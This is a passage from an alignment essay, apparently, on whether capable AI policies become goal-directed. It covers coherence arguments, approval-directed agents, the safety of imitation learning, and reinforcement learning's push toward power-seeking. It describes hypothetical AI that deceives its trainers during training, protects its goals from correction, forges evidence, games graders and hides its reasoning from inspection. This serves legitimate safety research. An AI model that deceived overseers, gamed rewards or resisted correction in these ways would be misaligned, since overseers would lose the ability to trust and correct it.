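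The incentive to fix inconsistent choices may also be weak. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Kaj Sotala, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and a co-author accept that an AI could develop as Omohundro describes, but they think that showing this is likely requires further assumptions. People aren't expected utility maximisers. They buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, yet they rarely lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly. A machine that was about as hard to exploit would have little reason to rebuild itself. A maximiser would try to eliminate even tiny avoidable losses, but this machine isn't a maximiser yet. This is a serious problem for Omohundro, since his argument was meant to cover flaws that nobody is exploiting, which harm a machine least.

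The same critics point out that the change could be dangerous by the machine's own standards. A maximiser will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A machine that doesn't fully understand what it values might leave one of those values out of the function, and its later versions would have no reason to put it back. The machine could therefore prefer to tolerate some inconsistency.

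### Grace's argument for a force

Grace's own argument, in her 2021 essay for AI Impacts, is more modest than Omohundro's. She was replying to Shah's objection that coherence rules nothing out, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace agrees, but thinks coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. In her view, the theorems point to an incentive that may act on the agent, its makers or its competitors, but they don't prove what any of these will do.

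Her main example is a creature that trades coloured balls. It is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. A trader might sell it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and buy the ball back for ten. The creature would have the same number of red balls as before and five fewer blue ones. After 20 such rounds, it would have lost 100 blue balls.

Suppose the creature notices its inconsistency and corrects it. In principle it could become coherent in many ways, such as by coming to want exactly the sequence of trades it has been making, red squares, or a ride on a dolphin. Grace thinks it much more likely to settle on a fixed price, say twelve blue balls for a red one, which would leave it much the same as before but less conflicted.

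The corrected agent would also look more goal-directed, because its trades would no longer cancel out and it would end up with more of the balls it wanted all along. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the main business. Settling on either plan would take the company further. If she is right that correction usually works like this, coherence and goal-directedness will tend to increase together, even though an agent can logically have one without the other.

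Grace also explains why a policy that looks coherent from the outside can still face this pressure. Two couples are sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car moves, so an observer could describe both couples as wanting to stay put. But the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off. Similarly, a policy whose parts conflict may change its behaviour once something resolves the conflict.

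The argument assumes that a policy has something like preferences inside it, separate from its behaviour. In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows how to define these for a real system. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game, which have something to do with health but would be little help to a doctor trying to design an artificial liver. Grace had conceded in a footnote that it isn't clear what counts as a preference.

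In the same discussion, she distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strong goals, meaning the consistent and effective pursuit of outcomes. The force she described moves a system from weak goals to strong ones, and she thought it probably doesn't act on a system with no goals. Weak goals may be a modest assumption for a policy that imitates people or is trained on task outcomes, but the theorem doesn't show that such a policy has them.

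Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent, but she warns against reading too much into this, since computers have done some things in far less time than evolution took. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an entity can make itself more consistent only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic loss big enough to matter, treats that loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. A trained network with fixed parameters usually can't alter its own preferences, but its developers can alter the network. One way to find out whether they make networks more consistent in practice is to measure whether larger models choose more consistently.

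### The assumptions that carry the weight

Completeness requires a policy to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A policy might do neither when choosing between a fast delivery that risks damaging the parcel and a slow, safe one. If it were indifferent, making the fast delivery slightly cheaper would settle the choice, but it might not. Defenders of the axiom reply that such a policy could swap the fast delivery for the slow one, then swap the slow one for a slightly worse version of the fast one, ending up worse off than it started. Whether the policy would ever have to make the second swap is disputed, and *There are no coherence theorems* denies that the theorems show it would.

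The argument also assumes that preferences are over fairly ordinary outcomes. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them, because they wanted the visit. An agent's swaps could be justified in the same way if it likes trading. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that any sequence of choices could be rational if outcomes could be distinguished without limit. It therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. This is a standard for how agents should choose, and a trained policy may not meet it.

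In practice, pressure from a policy's makers may change it more than any inconsistency it detects in itself. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature is coherent, so it has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the creature then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money, and the owner has a reason to correct it. This pressure pushes a policy towards consistency with its owner's preferences. That is better for policy alignment than a drift towards maximising an arbitrary goal, but only to the extent that the owner notices what the policy is doing.

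Finally, inconsistency does harm only if the right choices come up in the right order and the losses add up. This can happen without a swindler, as when the driver burns fuel going between Memphis, New York and Chicago. An AI agent that manages a budget for months, among other agents looking for an advantage, is in this position. But a model that answers separate questions and keeps nothing from one to the next can prefer A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday without losing anything.

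## The case that a competent policy can remain a policy

A policy can estimate what people want, and even plan how to bring it about, while choosing its actions on some other basis. Christiano relies on this possibility to defend the approval-directed agent, which he described in *Approval directed agents* (2014). The agent chooses according to its own estimate of how highly its overseer would rate each option if she thought about it at length.

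In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replies to the objection that goals are easier to learn than policies. He sees inferring goals and seeking approval as complements. In his example, someone working for an alien overseer could earn its approval by watching the aliens, using inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what they value, and helping them get it. An approval-directed agent can do this too, so over the long run it should earn at least as much approval as an agent that only infers goals and pursues them.

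The two agents behave differently when the estimate is wrong. An approval-directed robot courier may make the same mistake as the delivery firm that studied its couriers, and conclude that people value parcels being scanned. But it uses this conclusion only to predict what the dispatcher would approve of, along with other evidence such as her complaints about wasted time. If it predicts that she would object to a second scan, it moves on, even though scanning again would serve the inferred goal.

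Rating individual decisions takes a lot of effort, but Christiano thinks the agent needs few ratings. A handful could confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes she wants, and the agent could learn which outcomes those are from ordinary records of what people do.

The overseer's judgement is a more serious limit. The agent acts only when an option looks good to both of them, so at chess it plays the moves she thinks are good, which may not be the best. To address this, Christiano proposes that she rate actions with the help of another approval-directed agent, so that the pair can evaluate more than she could alone. He says this bootstrapping is central to his optimism, and the claim that such a policy could be highly competent depends on it.

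In return, he expects mistakes to do less damage. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent will do its work half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of her values.

### Approval inside the agent's reasoning

An agent that predicts an overseer's ratings might choose its calculations by how much they improve its predictions. Its reasoning would then pursue the goal of accurate prediction, even while it chose its actions for approval. Christiano proposes that the agent choose its calculations the same way it chooses its actions, by whether the overseer would approve of them.

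Suppose the robot has to report a late delivery to the dispatcher. It could raise its expected rating by studying which phrases make her overlook delays. If it chooses calculations for their effect on its ratings, it will do this study whenever it expects the study to raise them. If it instead chooses calculations by whether she would approve of them, it first estimates what she would think of the study. She would presumably object, so the robot never learns the phrases.

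The rule can't apply at every level. A program moves a number from one part of memory to another because that is the next instruction, and checking whether anyone approves would itself involve moving numbers. Christiano accepts this and points out that goal-directed systems have the same limit, since their lowest-level steps also follow from the code without reference to the goal.

### Whether seeking approval is still maximising

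IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* sets out two existing doubts about building "act-based" agents, Christiano's term for agents that follow people's short-term preferences about what to do next. One is that an agent that maximises approval is still maximising something, so it might trick the overseer into giving high ratings.

Part of the answer depends on when the human gives the rating. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) contrasts an agent that maximises the human's eventual evaluation with one whose plans the human evaluates now, before it acts. Suppose the robot could forge a delivery receipt. If it aims for the rating the dispatcher will give after seeing the receipt, forging one raises its rating. If she rates the plan in advance, she will give forgery a low rating, because she has not yet been deceived.

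IssaRice gives another of Christiano's answers: the agent searches over single actions, so a deception that takes five steps would need the overseer's approval at every step. IssaRice notes that this depends on what counts as one action. "Keep the customer happy this month" leaves plenty of room for a scheme, unlike "walk to the door."

These answers reduce the incentive to change the overseer's mind, but the agent may still exploit her existing mistakes, or the mistakes of whatever predicts her ratings. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives the top score to one action in 10,000, and all of those actions are harmful. An agent that considers ten options will come across one about once in 1,000 decisions. An agent that considers a million options will find about a hundred in every decision, and may well take one if it chooses the option with the highest score. Approval-direction is therefore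 an alternative to goal pursuit when the search is modest, but the difference shrinks as the search grows. Internal approval would help if it stopped the agent from looking for such options. IssaRice quotes a critic who complains that the proposal doesn't specify the mathematics that would replace maximising, so it may turn out to be maximising after all.

The 2026 essay adds two practical problems. An overseer can't inspect every plan a machine considers, since even one human considers millions a year in ordinary life. A learned substitute has to judge the plans for her, and its judgements may differ from hers. The substitute is also limited to her knowledge, so it can't evaluate a plan that relies on physics she has never heard of.

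The essay uses human pride as evidence that the design is possible. A man who is proud of his honesty may admire somebody who prizes honesty, and would love to have that person's approval. He still won't usually try to get it by deceit, because he imagines that the person would be appalled by the plan. This shows that imagined approval can keep an intelligent mind from manipulating the real person. But other motives can outweigh this restraint, so the example doesn't show that it is reliable, and the essay claims no method for building it into a machine.

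Researchers are also working on a related but more modest idea. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner describes MONA, a method that gives a model two rewards at each step. One is for the immediate outcome, and the other reflects how much sense people think the step makes for the long run. The first is often zero in the middle of a task, so for much of the task the model's guidance comes from people's foresight.

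The second doubt in IssaRice's summary is that the best way to predict the overseer may involve parts inside the agent that pursue goals, and that those parts might eventually overpower the approval-seeking layer around them. According to IssaRice, Christiano replies that the overseer should be much smarter than the agent in training, which makes problems easier to detect, and that developers can train for good behaviour in the worst case. These replies address how to catch or prevent harm from such parts, but they give no reason to think that the parts won't form.

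### Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation

Imitation raises the same doubt more simply, because the model only has to do what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. But training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and an advanced one should come close. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs a very careful account of how training would miss such a safe target.

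This conclusion is narrower than "imitators are safe", since a good copy of a dishonest person will be dishonest. It is also not an objection to planning as such. Cohen and Hutter then rebut six accounts of how an imitator could become dangerous, three of which directly concern whether copying people produces a system with its own goals.

**The simplicity of acting optimally.** Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible model trained on human decisions should recover roughly, but probably not exactly, the planning that produced them. For instance, a person might plan over a limited period, and the model might learn to plan without the limit. Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a shorter description than "achieve X as a human would". If some of the human actions in the data fit the shorter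 description, the imitator may adopt it, and the best possible way to achieve X may include taking control of everyone who could interfere.

They reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and a model that acts like a person in most situations but optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than one that acts like a person throughout. Developers couldn't avoid this by collecting only optimal actions, because people can't generally recognise which actions are optimal, and no human has ever acted optimally in the relevant sense. Somebody who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is very thorough, but is still easy to distinguish from somebody who takes over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. The worry relies on two standards of competence, one by which the human data look optimal and a far more extreme one by which the imitator would be dangerous.

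**The planner whose output goes nowhere.** Yudkowsky has argued, much as Dai did, that a model able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. The fear is that this planning routine will then find that controlling people would serve its goals, and will control them.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and outputs a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes. The routine may produce keystrokes that would send emails and move money, but those keystrokes have no effect unless something types them. The routine has only written values into the machine's memory, which the imitator uses to predict a person. To act on the world directly, the routine would have to treat writing those values as its action and plan based on the consequences. Predicting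 people doesn't require this, because people don't plan by choosing what to write into the imitator's memory.

This argument is convincing against the worry that a planner will break out, but it rules out only the possibility that the planning routine has goals of its own, separate from those of the person being imitated. It doesn't show that the planning is harmless. As with the courier and the flood, an imitator that acts on its predictions still carries out that person's plans.

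**Training gradually removes a hidden agent.** Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a learned optimiser might behave well during training to avoid modification, and pursue its own goal afterwards. In an imitator, this would require a part that works out what a person would do, and an agent that outputs that answer until training ends.

To deceive its trainers, such an agent would have to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect people. Cohen and Hutter think its work gives it no reason to believe any of this. As far as it can tell, the computation could be the whole world. It exists because it helps the network make accurate predictions, so it has no need to consider anything that happens after a prediction is finished.

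They also argue that the agent couldn't protect itself. During training, its only job is to approve the answer that the imitating part has produced, which they say takes no ability. Each round of training adjusts the network's numbers, including those that make up the agent, to make its predictions more accurate. Nothing preserves the agent's private goal, and the network's predictions would improve if that part were used to spot exceptions instead. The agent can't steer the adjustments either, because it can only approve the answer or not, and a worse answer would bring corrections that damage the agent.

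The agent and the imitating part might share some weights. The comparison offered for this case is a network that learns to name both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its training continues on pictures alone, its ability to name artists will fade.

They don't regard this argument as conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is designed. It also doesn't establish how fast the process happens. Training changes a number in the network only to the extent that the number affects the output, so a part that barely affects the output may change very slowly and could still be there when training ends.

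### When the copy is imperfect

All this assumes that the machine is a good imitator, but it may be unable to do what a person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise lets the pile collapse. A robot learning from this person needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in exactly the same way. If it always fails, it matches the person's behaviour 5% of the time, whereas if it always stacks the blocks it never matches, because the person never takes ten seconds. The robot therefore imitates best by failing every time, according to this measure and several others in common use.

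People want the robot to do something the person never did. Christiano concludes that a real imitator is not guaranteed to do only what the person would do, and that nobody should want that guarantee. He thinks the sensible fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. Maximising a score brings back the problem of searching for mistakes in it.

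He suggests a partial repair in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which the person adapts too. An evaluator model tries to tell the person's performance from the robot's. The robot and the person each try to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task. In the blocks example, the person would slow down until both normally took ten seconds. Only the person aims at any result in the outside world. But the robot can learn only what both can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot doesn't learn to move at all.

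Imperfect copying weakens Cohen and Hutter's first argument most, because it removes the assurance that the model will be hard to tell from a person. It also makes Krueger's worry about a nearly correct planner more plausible, although he acknowledged that such errors may be relatively harmless. Cohen and Hutter's other two rebuttals are less affected, because a planner with its own goals, or an agent that only approves answers, is no more useful for imitating people badly than for imitating them well.

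### When there are no human examples

In the discussion under Grilo (2024), a forum post that shared the paper, Matthew Barnett raised a different objection to the opening argument. He pointed out that nobody has ever taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. There is therefore no data on what people would do with that ability, so an imitator has nothing to copy.

Vasco Grilo replied that people get less and less out of additional wealth, so someone with $10 million has little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion, and a good imitator of that person would be equally content. Barnett thought many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would. He was fairly confident that most people wouldn't want human extinction, but he considered this an extrapolation.

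Barnett still agreed that imitation is likely to be safe, because he doubted that imitators would ever have that much power. This offers little reassurance to anyone who wants a policy that is both highly capable and safe, because the safety depends on the policy's capabilities being limited.

Missing examples also weaken the reply to Krueger. Suppose a courier plans only to the end of her shift. A model that plans a year ahead would take better care of the van, so its driving would differ from hers, and training would correct it. But if the records include no choice where planning further ahead matters, both kinds of planning fit them equally well. The model also relies most on its planning routine in new situations, where it has no habits to fall back on, and an error about her aims could then go uncorrected. The argument about the hidden agent is the least affected, because a new situation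 won't restore the agent if training has already gradually removed it.

### After reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, and they consider such agents a serious extinction risk. Developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like.

Many systems combine the two methods. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty that keeps them close to a "base policy", which only predicts. The penalty is based on the probabilities that the two policies assign to an action. If the trained policy settles on an action to which the base policy assigns probability p, the penalty is proportional to log(1/p). With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 21 units for an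 action with a base probability of one in a billion, and less than five for one with a base probability of one in a hundred.

This works well if the base policy gives almost no probability to a person doing something harmful. In an unfamiliar situation, though, what the person would do is uncertain, so a sensible predictor gives some probability to strange actions. Cohen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning will exploit this. If a strange action earns a high reward, the policy can take it and still stay formally close to the imitator. They propose instead an imitator that requests help when its uncertainty is high, which reduces the risk but interrupts people.

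None of the three rebuttals fully applies to reinforcement learning. Rewarding results can favour the optimal action over the one a human would take. It can also connect the planning routine to the world, because training strengthens whatever computations led to plans that worked. And if an agent inside the network raises the score, training tends to preserve it. Whether these things happen depends on the rewards and the amount of reinforcement learning, but the argument about imitation can't rule them out.

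### Capable designs without a goal of their own

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) looks beyond imitation. He expects people to build goal-directed systems by default, so he wants researchers to look for other designs that are just as useful. He lists three, shown in the first three rows below, and readers who replied to him added several more.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
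|---|---|---|
| Instruction-follower with common sense | Interprets a request as people would, and lets them replace it at any time | Effective solutions that break human norms |
| Corrigible AI | Helps its overseers stay in control and correct it | Acting on its own judgement when they are wrong |
| Collection of AI services | One service might plan for an hour, and another carry out the next step and leave instructions | A single system that works towards distant results |
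| Oracle that ignores its own influence | Searches its knowledge for a fixed time and gives its best answer | Taking action, and shaping answers to their likely effects |
| Browsable world model | Lets people look up causes and try out hypothetical events | Planning by the machine, which people must now do |
| Logical reasoner | Proves or disproves statements from a database | Questions that people can't state formally |

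Some of these designs contain less goal pursuit than others. Shah notes that each service in a collection could still be goal-directed within its hour. He also warns that a logical reasoner would become part of a goal-directed system if someone asked it which action would maximise some quantity and then acted on the answer.

One can also describe Shah's three designs as maximisers. The instruction-follower, for example, could have the goal of carrying out orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy. Shah doesn't want that version, because a slight error in the goal could be disastrous again. He wants common sense to be part of how the system reasons, so that there is no separate objective to get slightly wrong. He doesn't claim to know how to build such a system, only that researchers know too little to rule it out.

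Wei Dai replied that the alternatives to goal-directed agents share some drawbacks. Goal-directed agents are economically efficient "for free", and competition may push other designs to approximate them. Designs that keep people involved also inherit people's weaknesses, such as being open to manipulation. Shah answered that goals also have to come from people, so the same weaknesses could enter that way, and that a real chance of catastrophe makes a system less efficient. But he strongly agreed with Dai that the alternatives lack a theory that would make them less confusing to think about, and he considered this their biggest drawback.

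### Planning that doesn't govern the policy

Defenders of policies can accept much of the case for learned optimisers. Christiano's agent may infer goals and plan for them whenever that helps it find approved actions. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator might need to simulate human planning. So finding search inside a network wouldn't refute them, as long as approval or similarity to human behaviour determines which plans become actions.

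However, nobody writes this deciding rule into a trained network. A commenter on *Recent AI safety work* quotes a warning from *Optimization and goals* that people might try to write a program that doesn't pursue a goal, and fail. Most software doesn't have this kind of bug, but "when you are programming with gradient descent, strange things can happen".

Developers would therefore need to look at cases where the plan and the rule conflict. Suppose a courier robot's planner finds that the quickest route crosses a private garden, which the dispatcher would object to. If the robot goes round the garden even when she could not find out that it had crossed, her approval probably constrains the planner. If it goes round only when she might find out, the planner probably determines what the robot does, and her objections are just another obstacle it plans around.

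## The case that it depends on what the policy is trained on

Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe does not cover reinforcement learning. Some researchers think the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning matters more than how competent a policy is. On their view, a policy that learned by copying people does not choose actions for their results, however good it gets. They think outcome-based reinforcement learning pushes it towards doing so, because this training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good final score, without showing the policy how to get one. Developers of language models now use both methods, starting with pretraining on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and adding reinforcement learning later. If these researchers are right, models should increasingly choose actions for their results during the later stage,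 which can be tested.

### Why a predictor has no reason to steer

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls models trained this way "consequence-blind". The earlier tokens come from existing text, and training treats them as fixed while it makes the real next token more probable. Training never adjusts the model to produce earlier text that would be easier to continue, because nobody knows what the right continuation of that text would be.

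Suppose a courier policy learns to predict people's moves from records in which they took the left door at a junction 70% of the time. The left door leads to a maze of rooms, where each of the next ten moves carries one bit of uncertainty. The right door leads to a corridor, where each move carries a tenth of a bit. The records already show which door each person took, so the policy predicts best by giving the left door a probability of 70%. Always going right would cut the uncertainty over the ten moves from ten bits to one, but the policy would learn to do that only if trainers let it walk through the building itself and rewarded it for predictable journeys.

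The same difference appears in the formulas for updating a policy. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ for the direction in which to adjust the parameters to increase whatever follows it. Imitation learning adjusts them along

∇ log π(a | s), where a is what the person did,

and the simplest kind of reinforcement learning adjusts them along

G × ∇ log π(a | s), where a is what the policy did and G is the total reward that came afterwards.

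Consequences enter through G, which has no counterpart in the first formula.

One standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as money, computers and not being switched off. The essay quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, who thinks consequence-blindness "should rule out most types" of it. A predictor has no incentive to acquire computers in order to predict better. It can still write the words of an ambitious schemer when the text so far suggests one, but then the ambition comes from the people and characters in its training data.

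*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* grants that a hidden optimiser could in principle survive in a predictive model, even if training gives no incentive for one. But every training step leading to it would have to serve prediction, which makes it hard to explain how one would develop.

### What changes when trainers score outcomes

Reinforcement learning credits an action for whatever it led to. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that the effect of this on a model depends on how much of its training is reinforcement learning, how long the tasks last, and how much general problem-solving they require.

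Task length determines which preparations are worthwhile. Suppose a courier can spend ten minutes fetching a master key that saves two minutes on each of its next 30 deliveries. If trainers score each delivery separately, the detour takes ten minutes and saves only two, so training discourages it. If they score the whole shift, the detour saves 50 minutes overall, so training strengthens it. Fetching the key is a small example of acquiring power. A policy trained only in one building may learn a habit of fetching keys. After training on thousands of different tasks, it may learn something more general, such as getting access to things first.

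According to the essay, early signs of this should already appear in today's models, because they get some reinforcement learning. Its possible examples are avoiding distractions mid-task and starting by logging in to a server that the task requires. These would be weak evidence, because a model could be copying conscientious human assistants, who do the same things.

According to the essay, three things should slow the change. Pretraining seems to teach more strongly than reinforcement learning does, it shapes the network first, and a helpful character rarely lowers the score (not wanting to harm anyone, for example, hardly affects performance on mathematics problems). The essay nevertheless expects developers to push training far enough to overcome these obstacles, because systems that pursue outcomes are useful. A leading laboratory may want them to speed up its own research. If it holds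 back, a rival may overtake it, and governments may impose restrictions too weak to stop others. On this account, people will almost inevitably decide to train such policies. Because this is a claim about competition, it leaves open, unlike premises 1 and 2, that somebody could build a competent policy of another kind.

### Byrnes on where competence comes from

Steven Byrnes (2025) draws a similar contrast by a different argument in *Foom & Doom 2*. Byrnes is a safety researcher who studies "brain-like AGI", a type of AI that doesn't exist yet and would learn as he believes brains do, through reinforcement learning and planning with a model of the world. He argues that random outputs almost never add up to a skilful plan, so there must be an explanation when a system produces one. For today's language models, he thinks 99% of the explanation is that people would produce similar outputs in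 similar circumstances. For brain-like AGI, he thinks 99% will be that the output is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out, for reasons that trace back to its rewards.

He illustrates the first figure with a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof at different points in training. The chances below are his guesses. The last column converts them into bits of selection, the measure Hubinger and colleagues use.

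| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters, before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

On these numbers, pretraining supplies 95% of the bits. As Byrnes argues, reinforcement learning mostly selects things the model could already do. But the number of bits doesn't show which behaviours are selected. Reinforcement learning made the proof 30 times as likely, and it could do the same for a way of cheating the checker.

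Byrnes thinks pretraining passes on people's motives along with their abilities because it turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the text is "a", the model learns to output "a". Brains don't learn this way. Someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that Ahmed wants some and that queueing gets it, but doesn't start queueing unless they want ice cream too, or want to fit in. An AI that learned only from rewards would likewise learn facts about people, including their feelings, and use them to pursue its own goals.

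Byrnes uses this to explain why current models seem nice and why that may not last. Pretraining leaves a lot of behaviour that is nice and stays nice, a little that is nice only until an opportunity comes up, and plenty that is rude or incoherent. Suppose the shares are 60%, 3% and 37%. Training on human approval removes the 37%, but people can't tell the other two apart, so those grow to about 95% and 5%. Training on checkable results then selects for success by any means. Byrnes expects this to increase the dangerous share, and cites reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more. He compares the tradeoff to an exchange rate, with developers giving up trustworthiness for competence. He thinks better training environments would reduce the loss of trustworthiness, but doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

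In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes extends the argument to superintelligence. He thinks only two sources of competence, imitation and consequentialism, can explain impressive feats in practice. He considers consequentialism "ruthless" by default because it maximises even a mild objective. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He cites decades of experience with consequentialist algorithms, which exploit gaps in their objectives unless someone prevents it. One program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

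He concludes that if language models keep getting their abilities from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and superintelligence will come from some other kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. If someone does get language models that far, he argues, it will be by making them rely on consequentialism too.

To support this, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented language, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that they would have to choose by testing results, and that the human text they were trained on will matter less and less as they keep learning this way. If each century of learning added as much material as the original text, that text would make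 up 1% of the total after 99 centuries.

Even so, Byrnes does not claim that every competent optimiser must be ruthless. People plan and learn from reward, yet most care about others, and he attributes that care to social instincts built into the brain's reward system. He is trying to work out how to write a reward function with a similar effect, but says nobody knows yet.

### Replies to Byrnes

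Some commenters on the 2026 essay accepted the contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning but rejected the dilemma. One argued that a perfect imitator of people would invent things, since people do, so a model that can't is just a poor imitator. A better one, the commenter said, might make discoveries while keeping the social instincts of the people it copied. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has invented. His claim is about very long stretches of unaided invention, so a model that solves one hard new problem doesn't refute it, and it will be difficult to test soon.

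Another commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could preserve a good character by continuing to train for it. Byrnes doubted that the character would survive unlimited learning from results. The commenter replied that character training could remain a constant share, such as a tenth, of what the model learns each century. This would prevent dilution, but the model might still learn only what good character looks like to whoever is scoring it.

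A third disagreement concerned selection. People evolved among others who were watching for cheats, and a person who secretly exploited friends would probably end up with fewer friends. A commenter expected similar pressure to work on AI, especially as developers can see everything a model does, run experiments on it and inspect its internals. Byrnes replied that evolution selected among many reward functions over the generations, whereas developers write one and train on it. He also argued that a ruthless planner can copy whatever helps a kind agent prosper, for as long as doing so benefits the planner. He accepted that inspecting a model's internals might matter, but expected that training the model against whatever the inspection found would teach it to hide its thoughts.

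When a commenter asked what would change his mind, he described two results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable results, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. These tests are demanding because every major language model starts from human text.

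### Whether a policy comes to want its reward

Reinforcement learning may give a policy a goal, but Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. Trainers use reward to decide how to change the policy, and what the policy ends up favouring depends on those changes. If the courier learned its two-line table by receiving a point per delivery, the finished table would contain nothing about points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Turner for the possibility that a model reliably earns high reward without having any concept of it.

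*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter article by the same researchers, describes an older experiment in which trainers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. This is a classic case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only during training. Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical example of red and blue doors works the same way.

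The CoinRun result is evidence against the simplest form of the conditional view, that rewarding an outcome produces a policy that pursues that outcome. It doesn't show whether the agent had a goal at all. The agent had an implicit goal if it would find a way round any new obstacle to reach the right-hand end of the level, but it may only have had a habit of running right that worked in many levels.

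One reply to Turner's argument is that reward and the intended task rarely match exactly. Suppose a dispatcher's ratings track real deliveries in 98% of cases, but in the other 2% a photograph of the parcel at the wrong door earns full marks. Over 10,000 deliveries, a policy that aims for high ratings has 200 chances to score better than one that aims for correct deliveries, so training will tend to favour it. But the advantage is small, and other features of training, such as a bias towards simple policies, can outweigh it.

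The other reply is that, before it has met those cases, the policy may avoid the wrong doors deliberately if it already favours real deliveries and understands how training works. The reward would change what it wants, which is also a reason for a person to avoid an addictive drug. This supports Turner's conclusion but isn't reassuring, because the policy would be protecting its goals from its trainers, and those goals might be wrong. Given both replies, reward may or may not become the policy's goal, which is a question for experiment.

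### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers often use an automated grader to score a model's outputs. If a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, this doesn't show whether it is doing what its developers intend or what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, in which the grader prefers one thing and somebody else prefers the opposite. They then trained one copy of a model to predict these documents and another to predict documents with the preferences swapped.

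The documents describe what the grader and users each want, but not how any AI responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Telling a model directly what the grader prefers would have been easier, but models sometimes recognise this as a test. Reversing both preferences at once matters because, if the documents covered only the grader, a model might assume that users want the same thing and go along with it for their sake.

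The measure is a difference between rates. For a feature f of the model's output, such as double quotation marks in computer code, it is

The measure is the rate of f when the grader favours f and users want the opposite, minus the rate of f when the grader favours the opposite and users want f.

A positive number means behaviour follows the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party each time in short programming tasks. In three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training rather than to the method.

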